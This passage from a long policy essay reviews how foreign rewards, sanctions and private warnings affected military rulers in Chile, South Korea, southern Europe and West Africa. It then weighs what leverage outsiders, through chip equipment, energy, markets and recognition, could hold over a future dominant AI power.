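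Later accounts do not entirely solve this problem. Barnes heard about the prepared proclamation from Matthei. El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Fallece Matthei, exintegrante de la Junta y excomandante en jefe* (2017) cites Matthei's statement in 2000 that he had rejected a decree handing all powers to Pinochet. MercoPress' *Pinochet's 1988 coup attempt* (2003) reports the same claim from Matthei's memoirs. These accounts are consistent, but all three come from Matthei. Even Pinochet's best-known line, "I am not leaving, no matter what", comes from one CIA informant, according to the National Security Archive.

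The evidence for the plot itself is broader. Zincke was an army officer, American agencies had sources in the army command, and Ricardo Lagos, an opposition leader who later became president, told reporters in 2003 that he and others had known of the plot at the time. Television viewers could also see that the results had stopped. It remains uncertain how far Pinochet would have gone if the junta had signed.

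The published papers were also selected to tell the story of the plot. The Reagan Library's guide to its Chilean files lists a folder labelled "Presidential Letter to Pinochet" and marks it empty. Reagan sent such a letter to Chun, but it is unclear whether he ever sent one to Pinochet. To show that the warnings influenced Matthei or Stange, historians would need Chilean evidence from before the meeting, such as a record of either man raising the American reaction in conversation.

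### The terms on which the military left

On 29 September Barnes explained that the constitution protected the armed forces whatever happened, and this accounts for much of the commanders' behaviour. Pinochet remained president for 17 months after losing the plebiscite. He could then stay on as army commander, and the new president could not dismiss him. After that he could sit in the Senate for life. The constitution also provided for some appointed members of Congress, outlawed Marxist parties and was very hard to amend.

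An officer in Matthei's position therefore had much to gain from a negotiated exit, which a second coup would have put at risk. A coup would also have destroyed the constitution that gave the regime its legal basis. The regime had written these guarantees itself in 1980, before the Reagan administration took office.

The United States helped to preserve the military's institutional power. Morley and McGillion write that it asked the junta for fairly soft changes but demanded major concessions from the moderate opposition, including acceptance of the 1980 constitution and of the armed forces' demand for an amnesty. Morley and McGillion regard the outcome as a political victory for the men behind the 1973 coup, since the military kept its unity and institutional power and the radical left was out of contention. This is a fair criticism of American aims, but the concessions probably made it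 easier for the commanders to let the result stand.

Patricio Aylwin's government inherited an army under Pinochet's command and kept most of his economic reforms. The guarantees protected Pinochet for about a decade. He gave up command of the army in March 1998 and took his seat in the Senate, but British police arrested him in London that October on an international warrant. When he died in December 2006, about 300 criminal charges were still pending against him in Chile.

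## What comparisons across many countries show

Researchers have also compared many countries, some of which came under outside pressure and some of which did not. These comparisons leave out most of the detail because they reduce each country to one row of figures per year. The three days in Seoul when Chun decided against using the army would appear only as part of South Korea's score for 1987. Most of these studies also measure how democratic a country became, so they do not separate the departure of the old rulers from the consolidation that followed.

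### Membership and smaller rewards

The best test of the Community's main inducement is a study of its successor, the European Union. *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz 2007) covers 36 post-communist and Mediterranean countries. The published version (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz 2008) gives the period as 1988 to 2004. The figures here come from the 2007 draft and may differ slightly from the published ones.

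For each country and year, they graded the Union's offer by size and credibility. The smallest offer was a partnership, with minor economic and financial help. Next came association, which included access to the Union's market, and then membership. They compared each year's offer with the country's political rights four years later, to allow time for an election. They took the political rights ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation, and reversed the scale so that 0 meant no democracy and 6 meant full democracy.

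The table gives two of their estimates, both in points on that scale, relative to a country with no tangible offer. The first compares countries with one another as well as over time, while the second compares each country only with itself in other years.

| The Union's offer | All comparisons | Within the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership, high credibility | +0.7 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
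| Association, low credibility | +1.7 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Association, high credibility | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Membership, low credibility | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Membership, high credibility | +3.2 | +1.2 |

Both columns account for wealth, life expectancy, trade with the Union and democratic neighbours. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz regard the results as substantively the same because the membership offer is significant in both. But the difference in size matters, because the 3.2 points partly reflect lasting differences between countries such as Hungary and Syria that the offer did not cause. The 1.2 points are a better guide to what changed when a country received an offer, and are still a substantial gain on a seven-step scale.

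The lesser rewards did much worse, and the estimates for those below credible association changed sign from one version of the analysis to another. Credible membership remained significant when the researchers used a five-year delay, replaced political rights with civil liberties, or left out countries that Freedom House already rated as free. Wealth predicted democracy just as reliably. The share of a country's trade that went to the Union was a less reliable predictor, but the trade data were crude. For example, every Soviet successor state started with the Soviet Union's figure.

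This is strong evidence about consolidation, but it has very little bearing on military exit. Because of the four-year delay, the earliest ratings in the main analysis are from 1992, after the communist regimes had fallen. The Union made its general promise of membership to the central and eastern European countries in 1993. It offered association at most to Algeria, Egypt and Syria, where officers did hold power. Turkey is a partial exception. Its generals had a formal role in government through a national security council, and parliament reduced the council's powers in 2001 and 2003, soon after the Union made Turkey a credible candidate.

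The Union also chose which countries received the best offers. In 1997 it opened negotiations with the applicants whose democracies were most secure. Leaving out countries already rated free reduces this selection problem, but the comparison still includes countries that were becoming freer for their own reasons. Börzel and Schimmelfennig (2017) found that democracy had improved overall in central, south-eastern and post-Soviet Europe over 20 years, but along distinct regional paths. Those regions received different offers, but they also had different histories and incomes.

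### Economic punishment

Sanctions have a mixed record even when the demand is small. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) used a global database to estimate that sanctions of all kinds succeed about 30% of the time. Asking a ruler to give up power is one of the largest demands a foreign government can make.

*Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), by the political scientists Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, estimates how sanctions between 1960 and 1997 affected different kinds of dictators' risk of losing office, correcting for the way governments choose their targets. Sanctions raised the risk for personal rulers, who depend on foreign aid and income from natural resources to pay their supporters. Sanctions had little effect where a party or the army ruled as an institution. Those regimes collected more tax and spent more on patronage and repression.

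The Greek Colonels fit this pattern, but many regimes are hard to sort. Pinochet dominated Chile personally, yet the other commanders refused him emergency powers on the night of the plebiscite. Putting his government in a single category would obscure this disagreement, which mattered most that night.

Other researchers have found that sanctions harm democracy and human rights. Peksen and Drury (2010), in *Coercive or corrosive*, used data for 1972 to 2000 and found that sanctions reduced democratic freedoms both immediately and in the longer term. Comprehensive sanctions did more harm than limited ones. Peksen (2009), in *Better or worse?*, found more torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and unlawful killings in sanctioned countries between 1981 and 2000, even when the sanctions were meant to protect human rights. Sanctions imposed by several countries together did more damage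 than those imposed by one, which counts against the usual advice that governments should act jointly.

One possible reason is that a ruler can use foreign hostility to rally support. LSE's *Sanctions can be counter productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes* says this happens when the regime controls the media and the country has weak social and economic ties to the government imposing sanctions, as in Cuba, Eritrea and North Korea. The crowds that turned out for Franco in October 1975 suggest that close ties do not always prevent this.

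Results look better for "democratic sanctions", which explicitly aim at democracy or human rights. In *Are democratic sanctions really counterproductive?*, Wahman and von Soest studied authoritarian countries between 1990 and 2010. Sanctions as a whole were not generally associated with more democracy, but democratic sanctions were. Democratic sanctions were also associated with a higher chance that the leader or the regime would change. The Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' summary of this work, *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, explains that the change was often towards multiparty elections or more civilian control, without reaching full liberal democracy. That is close to military exit, so this is the most encouraging of the sanctions findings.

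*Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights*, published in 2025, contradicts the earlier result, using new data for 1990 to 2021. Its main analysis covers 60 cases in which the United States, the European Union or the United Nations began democratic sanctions. It compares each target with unsanctioned countries that had similar recent histories of coups, disputed elections, protest, civil conflict and voting at the United Nations. On a democracy scale from 0 to 1, the targets fell behind by 0.06 in the year sanctions began and by 0.08 in the following year. For comparison, Hungary's score fell by about 0.05 between 2009 and 2010. Human rights also worsened, but this finding is less certain because trends in the two groups had differed slightly before the sanctions.

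Western governments had been moving since the 1990s from broad embargoes to targeted measures, such as asset freezes and travel bans for officials. The study found no sign that this shift had helped, and the results after 2005 were, if anything, worse.

Sanctions may not have caused the whole decline, because the matching counted coups and fraudulent elections together as "trigger events". The study notes that coups regularly lead to sanctions, while fraudulent elections now do so less often. Some sanctioned countries that had just had a coup may therefore have been compared with unsanctioned countries that had held a fraudulent election. A coup normally lowers a democracy score more than another rigged election does, regardless of the foreign response. The study acknowledges that the sanctioned group still had slightly more trigger events after matching, but according to the study, better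 matching would be unlikely to remove the negative effect entirely.

### How the choice of targets distorts the results

In *Are All Dictators Equal?*, von Soest and Wahman (2013) examined which authoritarian regimes the United States and the European Union chose to sanction between 1990 and 2010. Sanctions were more likely where democracy was low or declining, and where there were mass protests, poverty, high inflation or dependence on the sender's aid. Saudi Arabia, one of the least democratic countries in the world, faced no sanctions aimed at promoting democracy. Von Soest and Wahman argue that Western leaders want to be seen to act but not to fail, so they pick regimes that already look weak.

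A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 200 military regimes. Half are fragile, and 60% of these would leave power within five years without foreign involvement. The other half are firm, and only 10% of them would leave. Suppose outside pressure raises any regime's chance of leaving by 20 percentage points, and outsiders press 100 of the 200 regimes.

| Whom outsiders press | Pressed regimes that leave | Other regimes that leave | Apparent effect | True effect |
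|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 fragile, 20 firm | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | +50 points | +20 points |
| 20 fragile, 80 firm | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | −10 points | +20 points |
| 50 of each, but only failed threats lead to sanctions | 35 of 80 | 55 of 120 | −2 points | +20 points |

In the first row, a researcher who simply compares the two groups would estimate an effect more than twice as large as the real one. In the second row, the same pressure appears to keep juntas in power.

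In the third row, outsiders threaten 100 regimes, and the threat persuades 20 rulers to leave who would otherwise have stayed. Those 20 leave before any sanctions begin, so a list of imposed sanctions contains only the other 80 regimes, 35 of which were leaving anyway. The 20 successes are wrongly counted as countries that outsiders left alone, so the comparison shows no effect from the threats.

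The first problem is most likely to affect membership offers, because the Union favours countries that are nearly ready. Either of the first two could affect sanctions, since governments impose them in response to deteriorating conditions but also look for weak targets. Wahman and von Soest's encouraging result may therefore be partly due to regimes that were already shaky. Researchers can measure and adjust for protests or inflation, but they cannot easily adjust for an ambassador's private judgment that a general is about to give up.

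Researchers still disagree about how common the third problem is. Von Soest and Wahman think that a threat alone is normally too weak to make a dictator accept democracy, because he has too much to lose. That may be right on average, but a list of sanctions leaves out cases like South Korea in June 1987, when the United States warned Chun but imposed no sanctions.

Some researchers try to model both how targets are chosen and what sanctions do, as *Precision-Guided or Blunt?* does for American sanctions. Its results vary by type of right, but political rights and civil liberties still get worse. This makes it harder to attribute all the negative findings to how targets are chosen.

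### Elections after coups

Soldiers who have just seized power are more relevant to military exit than most of the governments in these studies. *Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov, 2008) covers 202 coups from 1960 onwards and records how long each country took to hold a competitive election. The share that did so within five years rose from 20% before 1991 to 68% from 1991 onwards.

The end of the Cold War may explain the change, because Western governments then became more willing to make aid depend on elections. If so, countries that relied heavily on aid should have held elections sooner than others, but only after 1991. The estimates fit this pattern. From 1991 to 2001, an extra ten percentage points of aid relative to national income is estimated to have raised the odds of an election in any given year by about 39%, which would turn a 10% yearly chance into about 13%. Before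 1991, aid made no reliable difference.

Their theory also implies that some successes of foreign pressure do not appear in datasets of coups, because the pressure prevents the coup attempt. Suppose a plotter has a 60% chance of seizing power. He values keeping power at 1, holding an election at 0.5, leaving the present government in place at 0.35, and failure at 0. If he would have a 70% chance of holding on after the coup, he would rule by himself, so the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, and he goes ahead. If losing foreign aid would cut his chance of holding on to 40%, he would do better to call an election after the coup. The attempt is then worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, which is less than the value of leaving the government in place, so he does not attempt it.

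Aid dependence is only an indirect measure of pressure, however. Goemans and Marinov did not record what donors demanded or threatened in each case, and the poorest countries may have differed from the others in ways that began to matter after 1991. Elections also do not always remove the coup leader. In the cases since 1991 for which they had information, he was out of power after 65% of the elections. In Gabon, for example, General Brice Oligui Nguema seized power in 2023, then held and won a presidential election in April 2025.

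Niger once seemed to illustrate the theory well. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) describes how General Salou Djibo took power there in 2010, then scheduled elections after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. Goemans argues that coup leaders had little choice because the Soviet collapse had removed the other main source of aid. When soldiers overthrew Mali's government in March 2012, *Coups and Democracy* (The Monkey Cage 2012) found some grounds for optimism in the same research, since Mali depended on Western aid. Mali held elections in 2013, but the army overthrew the winner in 2020.

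### Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after 2020

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had 15 members and stronger rules against coups than most regional organisations. It also had economic leverage over Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which are landlocked, depend on their neighbours' ports, and share a currency and a central bank with several other members.

ECOWAS's first sanctions against Mali's military rulers seemed to work, but only briefly. After officers removed President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020, ECOWAS closed borders and stopped financial transfers. The officers appointed a civilian-led transitional government, and ECOWAS lifted the sanctions in October. But Colonel Assimi Goïta, who had led the coup, became vice-president, and in May 2021 he removed the civilian leaders and took over.

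Goïta's government had promised elections in February 2022 but then said it might need up to five years to hold them. On 9 January 2022 ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali, stopped most trade except in essentials such as food, medicine and fuel, and froze the state's assets at the regional central bank. Mali missed debt payments. Large crowds in Bamako protested against the sanctions, and Guinea, also ruled by a junta, kept its border open. ECOWAS lifted the main measures in July, after the junta set a presidential election for February 2024. The junta later postponed that election and did not hold it.

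Burkina Faso faced milder penalties. It had two coups in 2022, the second led by Captain Ibrahim Traoré. ECOWAS suspended the country from its institutions but accepted a two-year transition and imposed no trade embargo. In May 2024 the authorities extended Traoré's rule by five years.

The harshest response was to the coup in Niger. On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took power. Four days later ECOWAS gave the soldiers a week to restore Bazoum and said it might use force. It closed borders, halted trade and financial transactions, and froze Niger's assets. Nigeria cut off electricity exports, which had covered about 70% of Niger's supply. By October the junta had reduced its planned budget for the year by 40%.

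The military threat was easy to doubt. Nigeria would have had to provide many of the troops, and its Senate urged the president to look for another solution before the week was over. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves. After the deadline passed, ECOWAS ordered a standby force to prepare, but no soldiers crossed the border. In February 2024 the bloc lifted most of the sanctions, although Bazoum was still a prisoner.

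Russia made defiance easier, chiefly by providing security. Fighters from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, reached Mali at the end of 2021, and French troops left the following year. Russian military instructors arrived in Niger in April 2024, and American forces withdrew by September. Russia also protected Mali at the UN Security Council, where it blocked a statement supporting the ECOWAS sanctions in January 2022 and vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions in August 2023. Russia could not replace Nigerian electricity or the port of Cotonou in Benin, but officers fighting an Islamist insurgency may care more about weapons and loyal bodyguards than about the price of rice. Niger found some money elsewhere, including a $400 million advance on oil sales from a Chinese state company.

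The three governments also reduced what ECOWAS could take away from them. They formed a defence pact in September 2023, announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the bloc, and formally left on 29 January 2025. ECOWAS asked its remaining members to keep accepting the three countries' passports and goods for the time being. This protected ordinary traders, but it also meant that the juntas lost less by leaving. Tiani was sworn in for a five-year term in March 2025, and in July a new law gave Goïta five years, renewable without an election. Together with Traoré's extension, these terms allow soldiers to govern all three countries until at least mid-2029.

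The pressure affected what the juntas said. Mali's officers installed a civilian president in 2020 and set an election date in 2022. Both times, ECOWAS rewarded them before they had irreversibly given up any power. The Greek Colonels had offered the Council of Europe a similar timetable in 1969.

These failures do not refute Goemans and Marinov, who ended their main analysis in 2001 partly because China's growing presence in developing countries might have changed the results. Their theory requires coup leaders to have no other source of support. The three neighbouring juntas also supported one another, so they are not independent tests. But Niger was very poor and dependent on aid in both 2010, when its soldiers called elections, and 2023, when they refused to, so aid dependence alone is a poor guide to what a junta will do.

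### Averages and the five earlier cases

The statistics and the case histories agree most closely that small rewards have no reliable effect. Frozen loans did not remove the Colonels, and a trade agreement did not soften Franco's rule. Partnerships and weakly conditional associations likewise had no reliable effect on the Union's later neighbours. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that the prospect of membership works mainly on governments that have replaced a dictator. Spain after 1975 resembles the later applicants in eastern Europe much more than Spain under Franco does.

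Portugal fits less well, since a modest offer of loans probably helped the moderate officers there in 1975. An average effect near zero is compatible with this, because conditional money may do nothing in most countries and still help where the government is already split and one faction wants what the condition requires.

Cross-country research and case studies conflict more sharply over military regimes. Escribà-Folch and Wright found these regimes fairly resistant to sanctions, but the generals in Seoul and Santiago gave way while the United States was pressing them. Part of the explanation is that the datasets record trade bans, aid cuts and asset freezes, but not last-minute warnings like those the Americans gave in both cities.

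The datasets also treat each regime as a single decision-maker, so they cannot show a commander refusing his president's order. To find out whether foreign warnings influence such officers in general, researchers would need a list of private warnings, including those that failed, and evidence of which commanders heard them. Governments keep much of that material secret for decades.

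## What outsiders could offer or deny a dominant AI power

A dominant AI power would be a state, company or joint project too far ahead in advanced artificial intelligence for rivals to catch or resist. None existed in December 2026, so nobody can check how one responds to outside rewards and threats. Any judgement has to rest on analogy with the earlier cases and on who depends on whom in the AI industry today, which are both weaker evidence than diplomatic cables or meeting minutes.

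### Who the outsiders would be

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that American companies will probably be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in American data centres and under American law. If one of those companies became dominant, foreign governments, suppliers, customers and investors would all be outsiders. The American government would also be outside the company, but it could change the laws the company operates under, which the European Community could never do to Franco. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that there is not yet a predictable balance between AI firms and the American state, and cites a dispute between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026. A foreign government that wanted to press such a company would first have to consider whether Washington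 would protect the company.

If the dominant AI power were a state, the outsiders would be other governments and the foreign companies they regulate. They would be trying to influence a state that could tax, conscript and go without profits for years.

The third possibility is a multinational project. In the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), two forum officials backed a call for "mid-sized economies" to develop advanced models together. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined such a project, it would include several makers of essential equipment, and the main outsiders would be the United States and China. A member could threaten to withhold its contribution, but it would risk its own share of the benefits.

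At present, an American company or the American government is most likely to become the dominant AI power, so the most useful question is what foreigners could deny the United States.

### Chip-making equipment and fabrication

Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, specialised chips that they install by the tens of thousands in data centres. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and, in some cases, 500 specialised chemicals. A few companies control the hardest steps. The shares below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain.

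| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), 100% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan, 92% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia (United States), about 86% |
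| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% |

The Taiwanese share comes from a 2021 source, before TSMC began production in Arizona.

Outsiders could hurt the leader most quickly by stopping deliveries of finished chips. Its data centres would keep running, but its computing capacity would stop growing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world total has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose the leader had 75% of the world's capacity, roughly the American share of advanced computing clusters in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If everyone else received all the new chips for a year, the world total would rise from 100 units to 330, and the leader's 75 units would be 23% of it. This example overstates the outsiders' leverage, because they would need the money, electricity and buildings to use all those chips, and an American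 company designs most of them.

A ban on new EUV machines would take time to hurt, because TSMC could keep using the ones it has. Withdrawing ASML's engineers might have an effect sooner, since they work alongside the machines and some of their skills come only with experience.

Arizona is the main substitute for Taiwan. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) reported plans to install equipment in TSMC's second Arizona plant in the summer of 2026 and to make 3-nanometre chips, which are close to the most advanced, there in 2027. Qualifying the production lines can take up to a year after the tools arrive. Wccftech's *TSMC Eager to Build an Independent Chip Supply Chain in the US* quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying Arizona will eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. The Arizona plants reduce the American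 need for Taiwan but still depend on ASML's machines.

ASML looks like the strongest lever any outsider has. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) says its machines could be used as a weapon to cut any country off from advanced chips. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this idea by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China ASML's immersion machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch imposed controls in June 2023, although China was a valuable customer. One former American official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

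None of the former American officials said they had avoided harsher measures for fear of Dutch retaliation. They had mostly wanted to stay on good terms with allies. ASML builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and their light source comes from San Diego. The United States also claims the right to control foreign goods made with American technology. Dylan concludes that a smaller country has leverage only if the leading power cannot replace what that country supplies, would lose more than it from a cut-off, and could not break the cut-off by escalating the dispute. The Dutch met only the first condition.

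The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from the United States, however, so the interviews cannot show what an explicit threat would have done, least of all a joint one with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, has made the Dutch bolder. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk. According to Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper that relays Western news agencies, the Dutch trade minister told parliament on 26 November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and would consider countermeasures if it passed. But the Dutch are defending their right to sell to China, which is a much milder step than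 refusing to sell to the United States.

### The record of export controls on China

The longest attempt to use chips as leverage is the American campaign against China. The country has been unable to buy EUV lithography machines since 2019, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

The controls have deprived China of a great deal of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest component. Epoch AI does not expect China to make advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

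Satellite images show the gap in computing power between China and the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The 90% confidence range is 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Horinger is only one site, but it is probably among the largest in China.

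These effects took years to appear, partly because Chinese companies stockpiled in advance. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29% in 2023, the year the Dutch controls came in. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained Taiwanese logic and South Korean memory, some of it smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last until 2026. A dominant AI power that expected to be cut off could also stockpile.

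The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to develop a substitute. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model in production on Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs and will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. But Huawei cannot yet supply the rest of the world. It has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it cannot meet Chinese demand, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML's finance chief warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's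 development of its own machines. ASML has an interest in saying this because it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, but DeepSeek's move to Huawei suggests that the warning has some merit.

China has far fewer chips than the US, but its best models are so far only "several months or more" behind the American ones, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that tighter controls could turn this gap into a commanding lead for the democracies by 2028.

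The US export controls on China are poor evidence about inducements. They were meant to hold China back, and the United States did not tie lifting them to any particular political change, so they gave China no reason to make one. The United States was also a leader acting against a follower. Followers that tried the same thing against the United States would have to manage without American patents, software and chip designs.

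### Energy and sites

Foreigners have much less influence over the electricity and land that American developers use. The Carnegie Endowment finds that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are increasingly limiting construction in the United States. American utilities, officials and voters control all of these, and could quite easily delay a company's next data centre.

Nigeria could cut off most of Niger's electricity in 2023 because it was the supplier, but no country supplies most of the United States' electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that American data centres used between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 140 in China. Electricity is also a poor substitute for chips, since China has plenty of power and its data centre site at Horinger is still far behind xAI's Colossus 2 in the United States.

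Outsiders would gain some leverage if they hosted more of the data centres. Forethought recommends that America's allies build secure sites for the leading developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. A host could then shut the sites down immediately by cutting the power. But the developer would lose only the capacity it had placed there, and it could move its most important work home beforehand if relations were deteriorating.

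### Foreign markets, data and finance

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others have considerable bargaining power if they combine their markets, capital and industrial data. It says their best opening is in robotics and manufacturing, where they have the factories and the records of how those factories run. Forethought similarly argues that AI creates economic value in combination with factories, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

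Losing these markets would reduce a company's income within months. A government that wanted military superiority might accept the loss, and both the company and the government could still rely on the large American market. Industrial data would be harder to replace, but withholding it would slow the leader's work on robots more than its work on software.

Customers can become dependent too, and a country whose hospitals and offices relied on a foreign model would harm itself by banning it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content moderation. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that a dominant supplier would seldom need to cut anyone off, and could instead adjust the flow of AI services as large oil producers have adjusted the flow of oil.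 Forethought is more hopeful, and advises countries to use AI heavily because a supplier would not want to lose a big customer. By Hirschman's reasoning, the side that could more easily find another trading partner has the advantage, and that would be the supplier if it were far ahead of all the others.

Outsiders have little financial leverage over the biggest companies. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2% of the country's GDP. Brookings gives a figure of $650 billion for just four of them, compared with $53 billion over three years for China's Alibaba. Unlike these companies, Portugal's government was short of credit in 1975, which is why the Community's loans mattered there.

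A younger developer that spends more than it earns is more vulnerable, because it must keep raising money from investors. Their refusal would affect it when its cash ran low, but other investors could take their place, and so could its government if it considered the company vital. Forethought proposes that allied governments buy large stakes in the leading developers once their shares are on the market, in return for promises of access. A shareholder can complain and vote, but if it sells in protest, the shares pass to another owner and the company keeps the money.

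### Recognition and the Paris Call

Membership in the European Community offered large, lasting benefits that nobody else could provide. The closest thing to such a group for AI powers in late 2026 is much less valuable.

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting where participants agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared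 risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the company Sakana AI. The United States and China are on neither list, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

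A country or company that stays out loses very little. It can still buy chips and sell models, and Bessent's presence suggests that it can still join the discussion. The Community's 1978 declaration on democracy was also vague, but an applicant that ignored it could miss out on a place in the common market. The Netherlands and Japan, which both make essential chip equipment, signed the Paris text, but it does not make the supply of anything depend on compliance.

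A guaranteed place in the chip supply chain would come closer to Community membership as an inducement. It is extremely valuable, and the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could together make it unavailable anywhere else. But the United States already has it, so these countries could only threaten to take it away. For China, it would be a reward. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But the American government decides whether China gets those chips, and a China that had become dominant without them would need the offer less.

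Access to the best AI is the reward that most resembles Community membership. It is valuable, and the supplier can renew or withdraw it every year. But a dominant AI power would be the only supplier, so outsiders would depend on it for access as Spain depended on the Community for membership.

Recognition without material benefits is worth most to someone whose position is insecure, as Juan Carlos's was in 1976. It might also matter to an AI company that faced hostile legislators at home, or to a joint project that needed the support of its members' voters. A state that no rival could resist would need it least. Losing recognition would probably do harm slowly, and approval from other governments could partly make up for the loss.

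### Whether the dependence would last

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that even the strongest power will still need others. American chip designers and cloud companies depend on Asian factories, memory and assembly. The factories depend on foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers depend on specialised parts from other countries. According to Dylan, the light source of an EUV machine has more than 450,000 components, and only the German company Zeiss makes the machine's mirrors. Chatham House therefore advises middle powers to make themselves indispensable in one part of the chain, and uses ASML as its example.

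Forethought worries that this dependence is temporary. Suppose the United States promised its allies access to its best AI in return for chips. Once it had superintelligence, it might break the promise, and it might no longer need its allies. Forethought imagines the United States producing 99% of the world's output. A country in that position could use AI to design the machines that foreigners withheld, and robots to build them.

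China's long struggle to make its own lithography machines supports the first view, but less than it seems to, because Chinese engineers did not have the AI a dominant power would have. Still, better AI would not remove every delay. TSMC needs up to a year to qualify a production line even with proven equipment, and a newly invented machine would need building and testing first. But the leader would only have to get by on its existing chips until its own factories were ready, not replace the whole supply chain at once.

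Threatening to cut off supplies is therefore useful only if the cut-off would weaken the leader faster than the leader could replace what it lost. This would probably be true in late 2026, because losing new chips would put the United States at a serious disadvantage within about a year, while replacing ASML would take much longer. If advanced AI made it possible to replace ASML in a few months, the threat would lose most of its effect.

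Forethought concludes that middle powers should bargain early because their leverage will shrink over time. The European Community, by contrast, could wait for Franco to die without losing leverage, because Spain was becoming more dependent on it.

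## Whether a dominant AI power would respond to outside pressure

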